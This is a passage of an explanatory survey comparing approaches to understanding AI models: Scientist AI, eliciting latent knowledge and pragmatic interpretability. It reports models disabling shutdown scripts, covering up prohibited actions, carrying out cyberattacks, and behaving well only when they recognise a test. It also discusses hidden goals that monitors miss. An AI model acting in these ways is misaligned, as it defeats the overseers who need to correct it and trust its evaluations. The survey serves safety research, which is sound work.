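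A later version of the design uses explanations to calculate its answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add an "Explainer", which proposes statements that bear on a question. The main network, now called the Predictor, estimates how likely those statements are to be true and averages its answer over the cases where they are true or false. If the question is whether wet grass means that it rained, the Explainer might propose "the sprinkler was on". The Predictor might give this statement a probability of 60%, and put the chance of rain at 10% if the sprinkler was on and 70% if it was off. Its answer would then be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 34%.

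Here the statement about the sprinkler affects the answer, and anyone can dispute it or ask for a better one. But the three probabilities still come from an opaque network. The Predictor can also answer directly, without such statements, and then there is no explanation to check.

### Whether short theories are readable

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the preference for short theories will favour readable ones. A short theory tends to split the world into many simple mechanisms, each with few variables, as scientific theories usually do. The falling ball example gives this some support. Training for prediction alone does not favour height and velocity over their sum and difference, but a preference for short theories does, because the rules for the sum and difference contain more terms in ordinary algebra.

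The advantage disappears if the language changes. In a language with single symbols for the sum and the difference, and none for height or velocity, the physicist's version would be longer. Translating between two such languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a dictionary. Mathematicians often ignore that constant because it doesn't grow with the theory, but it matters here because a difference of 10 bits changes the weights about a thousandfold. The paper calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open.

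Brevity can also make a theory harder to read. A compressed file is shorter than the original text, but nobody can read it. The shortest possible description of anything looks like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Requiring theories to consist of natural-language statements, mathematics or code excludes some unreadable theories, but a programmer can write very short code that nobody else understands. Readability would then come from the restrictions on the language, and brevity would help only among theories that people can already read.

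Those restrictions still admit theories that people can't understand, because code can contain a neural network. The 2025 proposal allows the world model to specify the parameters of a specialised learned predictor as "a solution of last resort". A small network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits to write down, so a preference for short theories strongly favours a simple formula at first. But if the network makes each observation twice as probable as the formula does, it gains one bit per observation and makes up the difference after about 16,000 observations, a small dataset by current standards. If no short theory fits the world well, the system will end up with an opaque one, provided that its search can find it. This may well happen with human behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubted anyone could model both readably and accurately.

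In imitative generalisation, the same network would score badly unless people could use it to make predictions. Scientist AI has no comparable test of whether anyone can use its theories, which probably makes it easier to build but gives less assurance that the result will be readable. As of 2025, researchers had used the proposed methods only on small problems, with theories that covered particular domains and were short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to write out.

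### Separating what is true from what people write

A system that learns from text learns what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label every item in the training data as either a fact or a claim. The facts would be measurements, proved statements and the outputs of programs that have been run. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time.

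One of their examples is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. Videos of falling balls can't refute it, since a ball released above an accelerating floor would meet the floor at the same moment as one falling under gravity. The training data would record only that the society's FAQ contained the claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable. The system should give the claim a tiny probability of being true because it conflicts with so much other evidence.

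Whenever a record shows that someone asserted X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even in subjects where the data contain few direct facts. Users can then ask for the probability that X is true, instead of the probability that somebody would write X.

This works only if the variable labelled "X is true" means that X is true. The authors expect it to, because one fact can explain many records. If a chemical is toxic, that fact explains papers in several languages, laboratory measurements and warnings on bottles. A variable with some other hidden meaning should fit this evidence less well and take more bits to describe.

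But "chemists believe that it is toxic" also explains the papers and the warnings with a single variable. The two explanations predict different results only where measurements contradict what chemists believe. Where nobody can take the measurement, the data do little to favor the fact over the belief, and these are the questions people would most want the system to answer. The problem would be harder still if the system's best theory had no concept corresponding to "toxic".

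Bengio and colleagues treat the intended meaning as an assumption that developers would have to test. They suggest checking whether the answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and whether questions about X get different answers from questions about what people claim about X. A variable that tracked expert opinion could easily pass the first check, and might pass the second wherever individual claims differ from the consensus.

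In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system can be trusted when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. He accepts that the method does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The paper's claim is more cautious. It shows that if the Predictor converges to the ideal posterior, confident answers that the posterior wouldn't support become rare with enough training. But the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

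The paper lists requirements for the marking procedure but doesn't specify the procedure itself, and it includes no experiments. The design calls for training the Predictor from scratch so that it doesn't inherit the tendencies of a language model that imitates people. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and worry that it could arrive too late to matter, given how fast the leading models are improving and how much it costs to match them.

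### What the 2026 theorem proves

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to pursue this research, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". The paper's main theorem concerns only how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident.

The designers first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimates, would raise the odds of that harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass the guardrail still raise the odds by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers. The odds for this test come from the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal will not count.

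The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training, then,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band at the start, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and assumes that some finite C exists and that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of occurring at the start. Both assumptions could hold with a C so large that the bound is useless, so the safety case depends on separate arguments that C and R are small.

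The argument about C is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards the dangerous ones. The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

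The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. That assumption would be unwise, because a Predictor that had learned one false generalisation, for instance that flattery never harms anyone, could make most of those errors together. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training loss. Nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Red-teamers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not show that R is small.

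The system's safety also depends on the ideal posterior itself being safe behind the guardrail. Many individually acceptable answers could together create a large risk, and Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to check or assume that they don't.

The theorem does not require the theories to be readable. Its Predictor is just a function that assigns a probability to each question, and the proof would still hold if the questions were in a code that nobody could decipher. Only the informal arguments around the theorem deal with readability. For example, the authors expect that if the system explained its data by a hidden malicious agent, the Explainer's statements would mention that agent, and people could find it there. They concede that the Predictor's internal activity might contain beliefs that it cannot express in such statements.

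## The case for letting the model learn freely and translating what it knows

Bengio and colleagues concede that their Predictor may have beliefs that it cannot express. Paul Christiano and others have worked directly on this problem. They would let the world model take whatever form predicts best, to avoid giving up accuracy, and use a reporter to tell people what it knows. The difficulty is making the reporter answer from the world model instead of telling people what they would have believed anyway.

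### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates its doors, traps and other machinery in combinations too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's view of the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

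A plan can produce a good video by stopping the thief, or by letting the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts in the second case that the camera will go on showing a diamond, its calculations must somehow reflect the picture. Owners who could ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an honest answer would reject that plan, even if they didn't know how the trick worked. Extra cameras would help, but a system that searches for plans with good-looking videos may also find ways to fool the new cameras.

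### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about cases people can judge, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training.

A direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's representation. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether any point in the room contains the diamond. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

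| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera and takes it | Someone has tampered with the camera | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

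People can correctly label every case except the perfect fake. If trainers use only the cases people can label, the two reporters give identical answers, so their training loss is the same. If a few perfect fakes slip in, training favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and miss the theft in five. The direct translator then has a higher loss than the human simulator because it disagrees with those five labels.

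So labels from people who can be fooled do not favour the direct translator, though training might still produce it. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a network would learn to translate, since it could reuse the predictor's understanding of the scene. But they wanted a method that would work however the predictor represented the world, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure.

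### Better labels, faster science and a borrowed model

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" next considers having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong.

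But a reporter could match the operator's labels without translating what the model knows, by checking for all 100 flaws as an extremely thorough person might. It would fail only on attacks beyond human knowledge, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through an undiscovered effect in its transistors. The operator can't label those attacks either, so better labels help only with attacks that people can understand.

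AI assistants could then help people do science and move that limit. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest and effective, but they see no obvious reason why science and gradient descent should need the same amount of computation to learn the same thing. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its predictions, whether or not anyone understands the change, while science adds knowledge that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than one that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. If people have only enough computation to understand part of what the predictor has learned, a plan that exploits the rest can still fool them.

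This reply is a conjecture. The paper says only, in a footnote, that it looks plausible on the surface and that somebody might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. It offers no measurements. The conjecture also matters only because the paper seeks a competitive method, one that adds little to the cost of training the predictor. The concern is that if honest AI costs far more, somebody will build the cheaper kind. Gradient descent's advantage may also vary by subject, and could be large in protein folding and absent in bridge design.

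If gradient descent finds better models, people could adopt them. Imitative generalisation is one way to search for such models. The vault's operator would then use the best model available for the money, and the AI would have no secret knowledge to exploit. Christiano and colleagues reply that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, a robber or a room. They call this an ontology mismatch. People could use the model to forecast every pixel of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

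The reply shows that a model can predict perfectly without letting people answer questions in their own terms, but it doesn't show that trained networks are like this. The authors thought it unlikely that an AI would reason purely in terms of atoms, and expected translation to be fairly easy if one did. They worried more about messy models whose parts people wouldn't recognise as concepts. They saw some structures they recognised in the language models of 2021 and many they didn't, but thought it possible that these models mostly used human concepts.

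Ordinary questions can have clear answers even when an AI's concepts don't match ours. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. Asked whether a chair is the one that stood there a minute ago, it should say yes if the chair has stayed there, and no if someone has swapped it for an identical one. In another example, people who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, talk to an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch influenza at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern these people call miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should say there was no miasma.

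People examining the alien model might eventually find which parts of it corresponded to diamonds, and the match might then seem obvious. But the authors could not say what would make a match correct for an arbitrary model, and without such a definition, trainers cannot reward the right reporter.

### Looking for something that favours honesty

If labels can't separate the two reporters, trainers could use some other difference between them, such as complexity. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because translating the predictor's terms into human ones sounds simpler than modelling how people reason, which the human simulator has to do.

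However, the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. In their example, observers see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift across the grid. A reporter needs an object's exact pattern of cells to translate a question about it. If the patterns are large enough, storing them takes more space than storing the observers' rules for how objects behave, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

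Another test compares a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose the vault's AI often reads one memory location over and over, which has a 49% chance of making the camera show a false diamond. The AI also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the camera shows a diamond about half the time. People don't know what the memory trick does. They think tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely, so when they see a diamond, they find both explanations equally plausible. A human simulator will therefore report a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both, whereas independent events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports chances of 49% and 1%, and about 0.5% for both together, as independence requires.

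Trainers could penalise the human simulator for the missing overlap, but a dishonest reporter might learn to fake it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore presents examining why a reporter's answers are consistent as the most promising approach. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, whereas a human simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. The paper admits that it can't say precisely what a "reason" is. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

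### Forcing the predictor to use human concepts

In the online discussion of the report, a commenter asked whether developers could prevent the mismatch by rewarding the predictor during training whenever researchers found its internal activity easy to read. A network with recognisable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one without them. This resembles Dalrymple's demand for a readable world model, except that gradient descent would have to produce the readability.

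"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that requiring the predictor to be understandable to humans would make it uncompetitive. If the best predictor is incomprehensible, a developer who excludes it ends up with a worse one, and someone less careful will build the better one. Changing the reporter is much cheaper. If the reporter costs a tenth as much to train as the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total training cost by only about 9%. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone could define readability well enough to train for it. A network might acquire neurons that look meaningful to researchers but play no part in its predictions.

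They agreed that the proposal might work if the loss of accuracy were small and developers accepted it. Their objection therefore depends on the size of that loss, which nobody in the discussion measured.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, invited the public to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal only had to handle the counterexamples already published to win a prize. The organisers then described new counterexamples on which the winning proposals failed.

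Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for another way to make predictions depend on human language. In their design, the part of the system that predicts the video has to get its information by asking the reporter questions. A human simulator's answers would leave out whatever people had missed, so they should lead to worse predictions than a direct translator's. But the reporter could encode extra information in its choice of words. If trainers restricted the wording, it could encode the information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

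Sam Marks's winning entry proposed penalising sudden changes of answer when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator's answer hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because a tiny edit to a sentence, such as adding "not", can completely change what it says about the world.

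Most of the entries explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center had already considered. But the contest made the remaining disagreement clearer, because most of the counterexamples rely on the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. No entry or reply tested that assumption on a trained network.

### Whether reading the world model would be enough

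Thane Ruthenis, another of the prize winners, has argued that full access to an AI's world model would be enough for developers to build an agent with a goal they choose. They would need to be able to read and edit everything the AI knows, but its plans and values could stay hidden. They could find the variable that represents the real diamond, as opposed to its image on the camera, and define a goal in terms of it. They could then discard the original AI's goals and build a new agent on the same world model to pursue that goal.

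Ruthenis expects world models to be easier to read than plans or values, partly because many parts of an AI have to use them. If a planner and thousands of learned habits all use the same store of knowledge, that knowledge probably has a consistent format, and researchers who worked it out could read all of the knowledge at once. Ruthenis also relies on the hypothesis that efficient learners converge on the same concepts.

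Ruthenis claims that developers could use an AI's human concepts to specify its goals. One critic objected that two agents can share every concept and want opposite things, which is true, but the claim doesn't require that an AI with human concepts have human goals. A more serious objection is that a world model may divide up the same facts in several ways. Depending on how developers trained it, it could contain several variables that roughly match "diamond", or none that matches well. In that case, developers could not expect to find the right variable in an arbitrary AI.

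Ruthenis also acknowledges some evidence against a single store of knowledge. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis expects more capable systems to be better integrated, because a planner may need to combine facts from any subject. The plan depends on this prediction.

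### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Many AI agents have no separate world model to read, because their designers trained them only to choose good actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must still contain one, in the sense that an observer can reconstruct it from the agent's choices.

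Suppose a robot's gripper picks up an object on 70% of attempts, and an experimenter wants to find that number by giving the robot goals. The robot can press a left button and aim for at most k successes in the next 100 attempts, or press a right button and aim for more than k. It has to use the same movement each time, so it can't fail on purpose. A capable robot presses the right button when k is 50 and the left when k is 90. It switches when k is near 70, which reveals the probability. The experimenter can repeat this for every action and outcome to build a complete model of how the robot's surroundings respond.

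If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall below the best possible, as a fraction. With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. With n = 10,001 it is at most about 0.7. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models. An agent that plans only one step ahead need not contain a model at all.

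The formula's guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the same agent with n = 101 could be wrong by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the event's true probability. It could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard. A rare way of disabling the vault's camera might therefore be missing from the recovered model.

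The original proof assumed that the agent sees the complete state of its surroundings and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that see only part of the state or choose randomly. An agent that randomises still has to learn about its world, although the model an observer recovers from it is less accurate.

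These results support Ruthenis's assumption that capable agents have world models, but they do much less to solve the translation problem. Richens and colleagues assume that the world has a fixed list of states and that the experimenter sets goals in terms of those states. To find out how likely the diamond is to leave the room, the experimenter must already be able to give the agent the goal of keeping the diamond in the room, rather than the goal of keeping it on camera. The vault's owners needed help because they couldn't check whether the diamond was in the room or only appeared to be there on camera.

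### From translation to formal explanations

Since 2021 the Alignment Research Center has tried to make the idea of a "reason" precise. It has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the parts of a network produce its output, with formal verification, which proves properties of programs. With a formal explanation of why a diamond normally appears on camera, the vault's owners could check whether the same explanation covers a new video. If it did not, they would be warned of possible tampering, even if nobody could put the explanation into words.

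Such explanations might also reveal dangers too rare to show up in tests. Suppose researchers can work out from a network's weights that it fails only when two of its parts go wrong together, and that each part goes wrong once in 1,000 cases. If the parts are independent, researchers can estimate the failure rate at one in a million without ever observing a failure. If they are not, the Center expects the network to contain some structure that explains the connection and can be used to improve the estimate. Jacob Hilton of the Center reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods that look inside a network outperform simple sampling at this task.

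The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the Center narrowed its goal to predicting a network's outputs better than sampling does, where sampling means running the network on random inputs. The Center conjectures that for every type of network, some method that works from the weights will do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

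The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) gives the main result so far, for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. The method starts from the distribution of possible inputs and calculates averages, spreads and more detailed statistics layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. For wide networks with random weights, it significantly outperforms sampling.

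A network with random weights has learned nothing, though, so it has no knowledge to elicit. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center plans to watch the training and record each new structure as it forms, because the structure might be hidden in the finished weights. This part of the work is at an early stage. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the Center's researchers, says that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

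The plan no longer depends on people understanding what the network knows. A program would use the explanations to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower that estimate. But somebody would still have to define a catastrophe mathematically, and the same researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. In the vault example, the definition would have to count a stolen diamond as stolen even when the camera still shows it in place. Checking whether a video looks good for the right reasons might help, but according to the Alignment Research Center, nobody has stated this idea as a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

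Christiano returned to the Center in 2026 as executive director. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes two bets behind the plan. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that gradient descent could do both. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The second bet is in some tension with the 2021 argument about AlphaFold, which held that explaining a prediction might take far more computation than making it. The new bet is easier to win in one respect, since a machine-made explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, but it still requires explanations to be computationally feasible for the largest networks.

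Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

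## The case for accepting opaque models and using explanations as partial evidence

Whether or not the Alignment Research Center's plan succeeds, companies keep releasing new models, and somebody has to decide whether each one is safe enough. Some researchers expect to keep making these decisions about models they only partly understand. They use an explanation of a model much as a doctor uses a test that is sometimes wrong, as evidence for or against a diagnosis that the doctor also checks with other tests.

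### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim at complete reverse-engineering, which means taking a trained network apart until people can account for everything it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave up that aim. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that tries to break a network's activity down into features people can name. The features never accounted for all of the activity, and the team couldn't tell how much error was acceptable. It learned more from practical tests. The features were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but detectors built from readable features mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's prediction.

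The team suspects that networks contain some understandable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the structure but very little on the rules of thumb. The team is willing to work with incomplete explanations that leave out the rules of thumb, but it still aims for faithful ones.

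Its members now start from a safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge an explanation by whether it predicts something. In one investigation, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion rather than self-preservation, because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. If that explanation was right, a clearer instruction should have solved the problem. The researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation that worked for Gemini does not cover every model.

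Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's earlier focus as a long-term effort to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It looks for misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and traces unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

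One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete theory of the network.

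The first reason weakens a method that the DeepMind team had found surprisingly powerful. The team explained Gemini's behaviour by reading what Gemini wrote. If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have to rely more on evidence from inside the network, which will become more valuable but no more accurate.

### How much an unreliable check is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. The auditor has a tool that examines the model's internal activity and raises an alarm if it detects such a goal. In trials, the tool raised an alarm for 60% of models with a hidden goal and 10% of models without one. Few people would call it reliable, since it missed 40% of the models with hidden goals.

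Bayes' rule gives the effect of its result on the auditor's judgement:

odds after = odds before × P(result | hidden goal) / P(result | no hidden goal)

The odds of a hidden goal start at 1 to 9. An alarm is six times as likely with a hidden goal as without one (0.6 / 0.1), so it changes the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Even from this poor tool, an alarm would be a good reason to delay the release. Silence multiplies the starting odds by 0.4 / 0.9, which lowers the probability from 10% to 4.7%.

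The auditor can also add a behavioural test with the same error rates and, if the two checks' errors are independent, apply the rule twice. The probability rises to 80% if both checks raise an alarm and falls to 2.1% if neither does.

The second check is worth much less if it fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose 30% of models with hidden goals can tell when they are in a test, and both checks always miss those models. Each check also misses one in seven of the rest, independently of the other, so its overall miss rate is still 40%. But the chance that both miss a hidden goal is now

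0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)² ≈ 0.31

instead of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After two silent results the probability is 4.1%, hardly lower than the 4.7% that the auditor had after one. Ten more silent checks with the same blind spot and no other faults would lower it only to 4.0%.

Something similar happened when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. More tests of the same kind would probably have given the same reassuring result. Lindsey's team instead weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test, using a direction in its activity that they had found by comparing just two contrasting prompts. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

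Even that figure is only partial evidence. The intervention did not remove all of the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, if the direction contained concepts related to misalignment and the intervention itself caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. The intervention was useful because its likely errors differed from those of the tests.

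Anthropic's researchers combined evidence in a similar way when they audited Claude Opus 4.6. They used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English descriptions (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The descriptions pointed to cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training does not directly reward the tool for faithful descriptions, so the team checked these cases with independent methods.

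To use Bayes' rule, an auditor also needs the error rates, which are hard to measure. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Nanda and colleagues admire one such exercise but doubt that its methods would work on a real hidden goal, because the investigators had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. They also warn that a lie detector might get an excellent score by detecting explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. If the auditor's tool catches only 20% of real hidden goals instead of 60%, a negative result lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 9%.

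### Asking the model to teach

People can also get evidence by talking to the model. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself and what it knows. Over a long conversation, the model works out what the person understands, offers explanations without waiting for the right question, and adjusts them as the person learns. The person should then understand better how the model works.

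One of their hypothetical examples builds on research that taught chess grandmasters some of the concepts used by AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. A conversational version might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then set puzzles that lead the player step by step to a concept people have no word for. In another example, developers question a model that has learned from the full history of their project, including failed experiments and their own discussions, and its answers show them patterns they have missed.

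Both examples assume a cooperative model. A deceptive one could use its knowledge of the person's beliefs to choose the explanation they would find most convincing, as the human simulator does in the vault example. Kim and colleagues accept that dialogue may miss important behaviour in deceptive models, and think direct inspection may be better for high-stakes safety work.

They suggest one way to make deception harder. Researchers could talk to the model while altering its internal activity, as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the effects of changes it didn't choose. A contradiction would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove deception. For example, Claude's description of carrying the 1 doesn't match its actual arithmetic, but Anthropic's explanation for the mismatch doesn't involve any intent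 to deceive.

Such conversations would also be difficult to evaluate. The person's replies are part of the method, so two people can have very different conversations with the same model. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to stand in for people in some experiments, and measuring practical results, such as whether developers fix faults faster. They also suggest having the model write a summary at the end, so that other people can check what it said. Researchers could also compare simulatability before and after the conversation.

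### The demand for guarantees

People who want guarantees can accept all of this and still object that tests only sample a model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. Testers would need about 3 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. If they stopped after 10,000 clean trials, they would probably release the model, and with 100 million uses a day it would fail about 100 times daily. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use. No number of trials will reveal a failure that occurs only in situations the testers didn't include.

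A rare failure must have some cause in the weights, but *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that examining the network isn't a reliable way to find it. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they can't be sure that they haven't missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, because a deceptive model's internal processes would be harder to fake than its behaviour. The paper rejects this argument because it holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

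One commenter on Nanda's essay proposed a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another agreed in principle but pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that they address. A third doubted that understanding 99.9% would be enough, because that part would include very many rules of thumb that make sense individually but might have unexpected effects together.

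Nanda concedes that current approaches will not produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and is pessimistic about every other method too. Nanda proposes using several imperfect defences whose errors are as unrelated as possible. These defences may work much better on the powerful systems that come before superintelligence. Those systems could already be dangerous, and could also help researchers find better methods.

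The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also depend on an estimate, in this case of the world model's error rate. Within that model, the guarantees cover even rare cases that testers would never try, but nobody has a world model good enough to support such a guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot.

Some critics think the pragmatists have given up too much. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer try to solve the central problem. The same critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful. A defender replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that it has, "in a strictly technical sense", given up on complete reverse-engineering. It still wants part of the field to pursue ambitious research, but would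 judge that research by whether it helps with practical tasks.

How much partial evidence is enough depends on what the model will do. A 2% chance of a hidden goal might be acceptable in a model that writes advertisements, but not in one that runs a power grid. Lowering that chance requires checks with different blind spots, and auditors may not have such checks. One commenter on Nanda's essay questioned whether finding deceptive models should be the main goal, since developers might also need ways to safely use a model they already know is scheming against them.

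## How much predictive accuracy a human-understandable model costs

Developers have less reason to settle for partial evidence about an opaque model if a readable one would predict just as well. Christiano and colleagues doubted that it would, because gradient descent may be more efficient than science, but they offered no measurements. Other researchers have compared readable and opaque models on tasks from solving small mazes to forecasting global weather.

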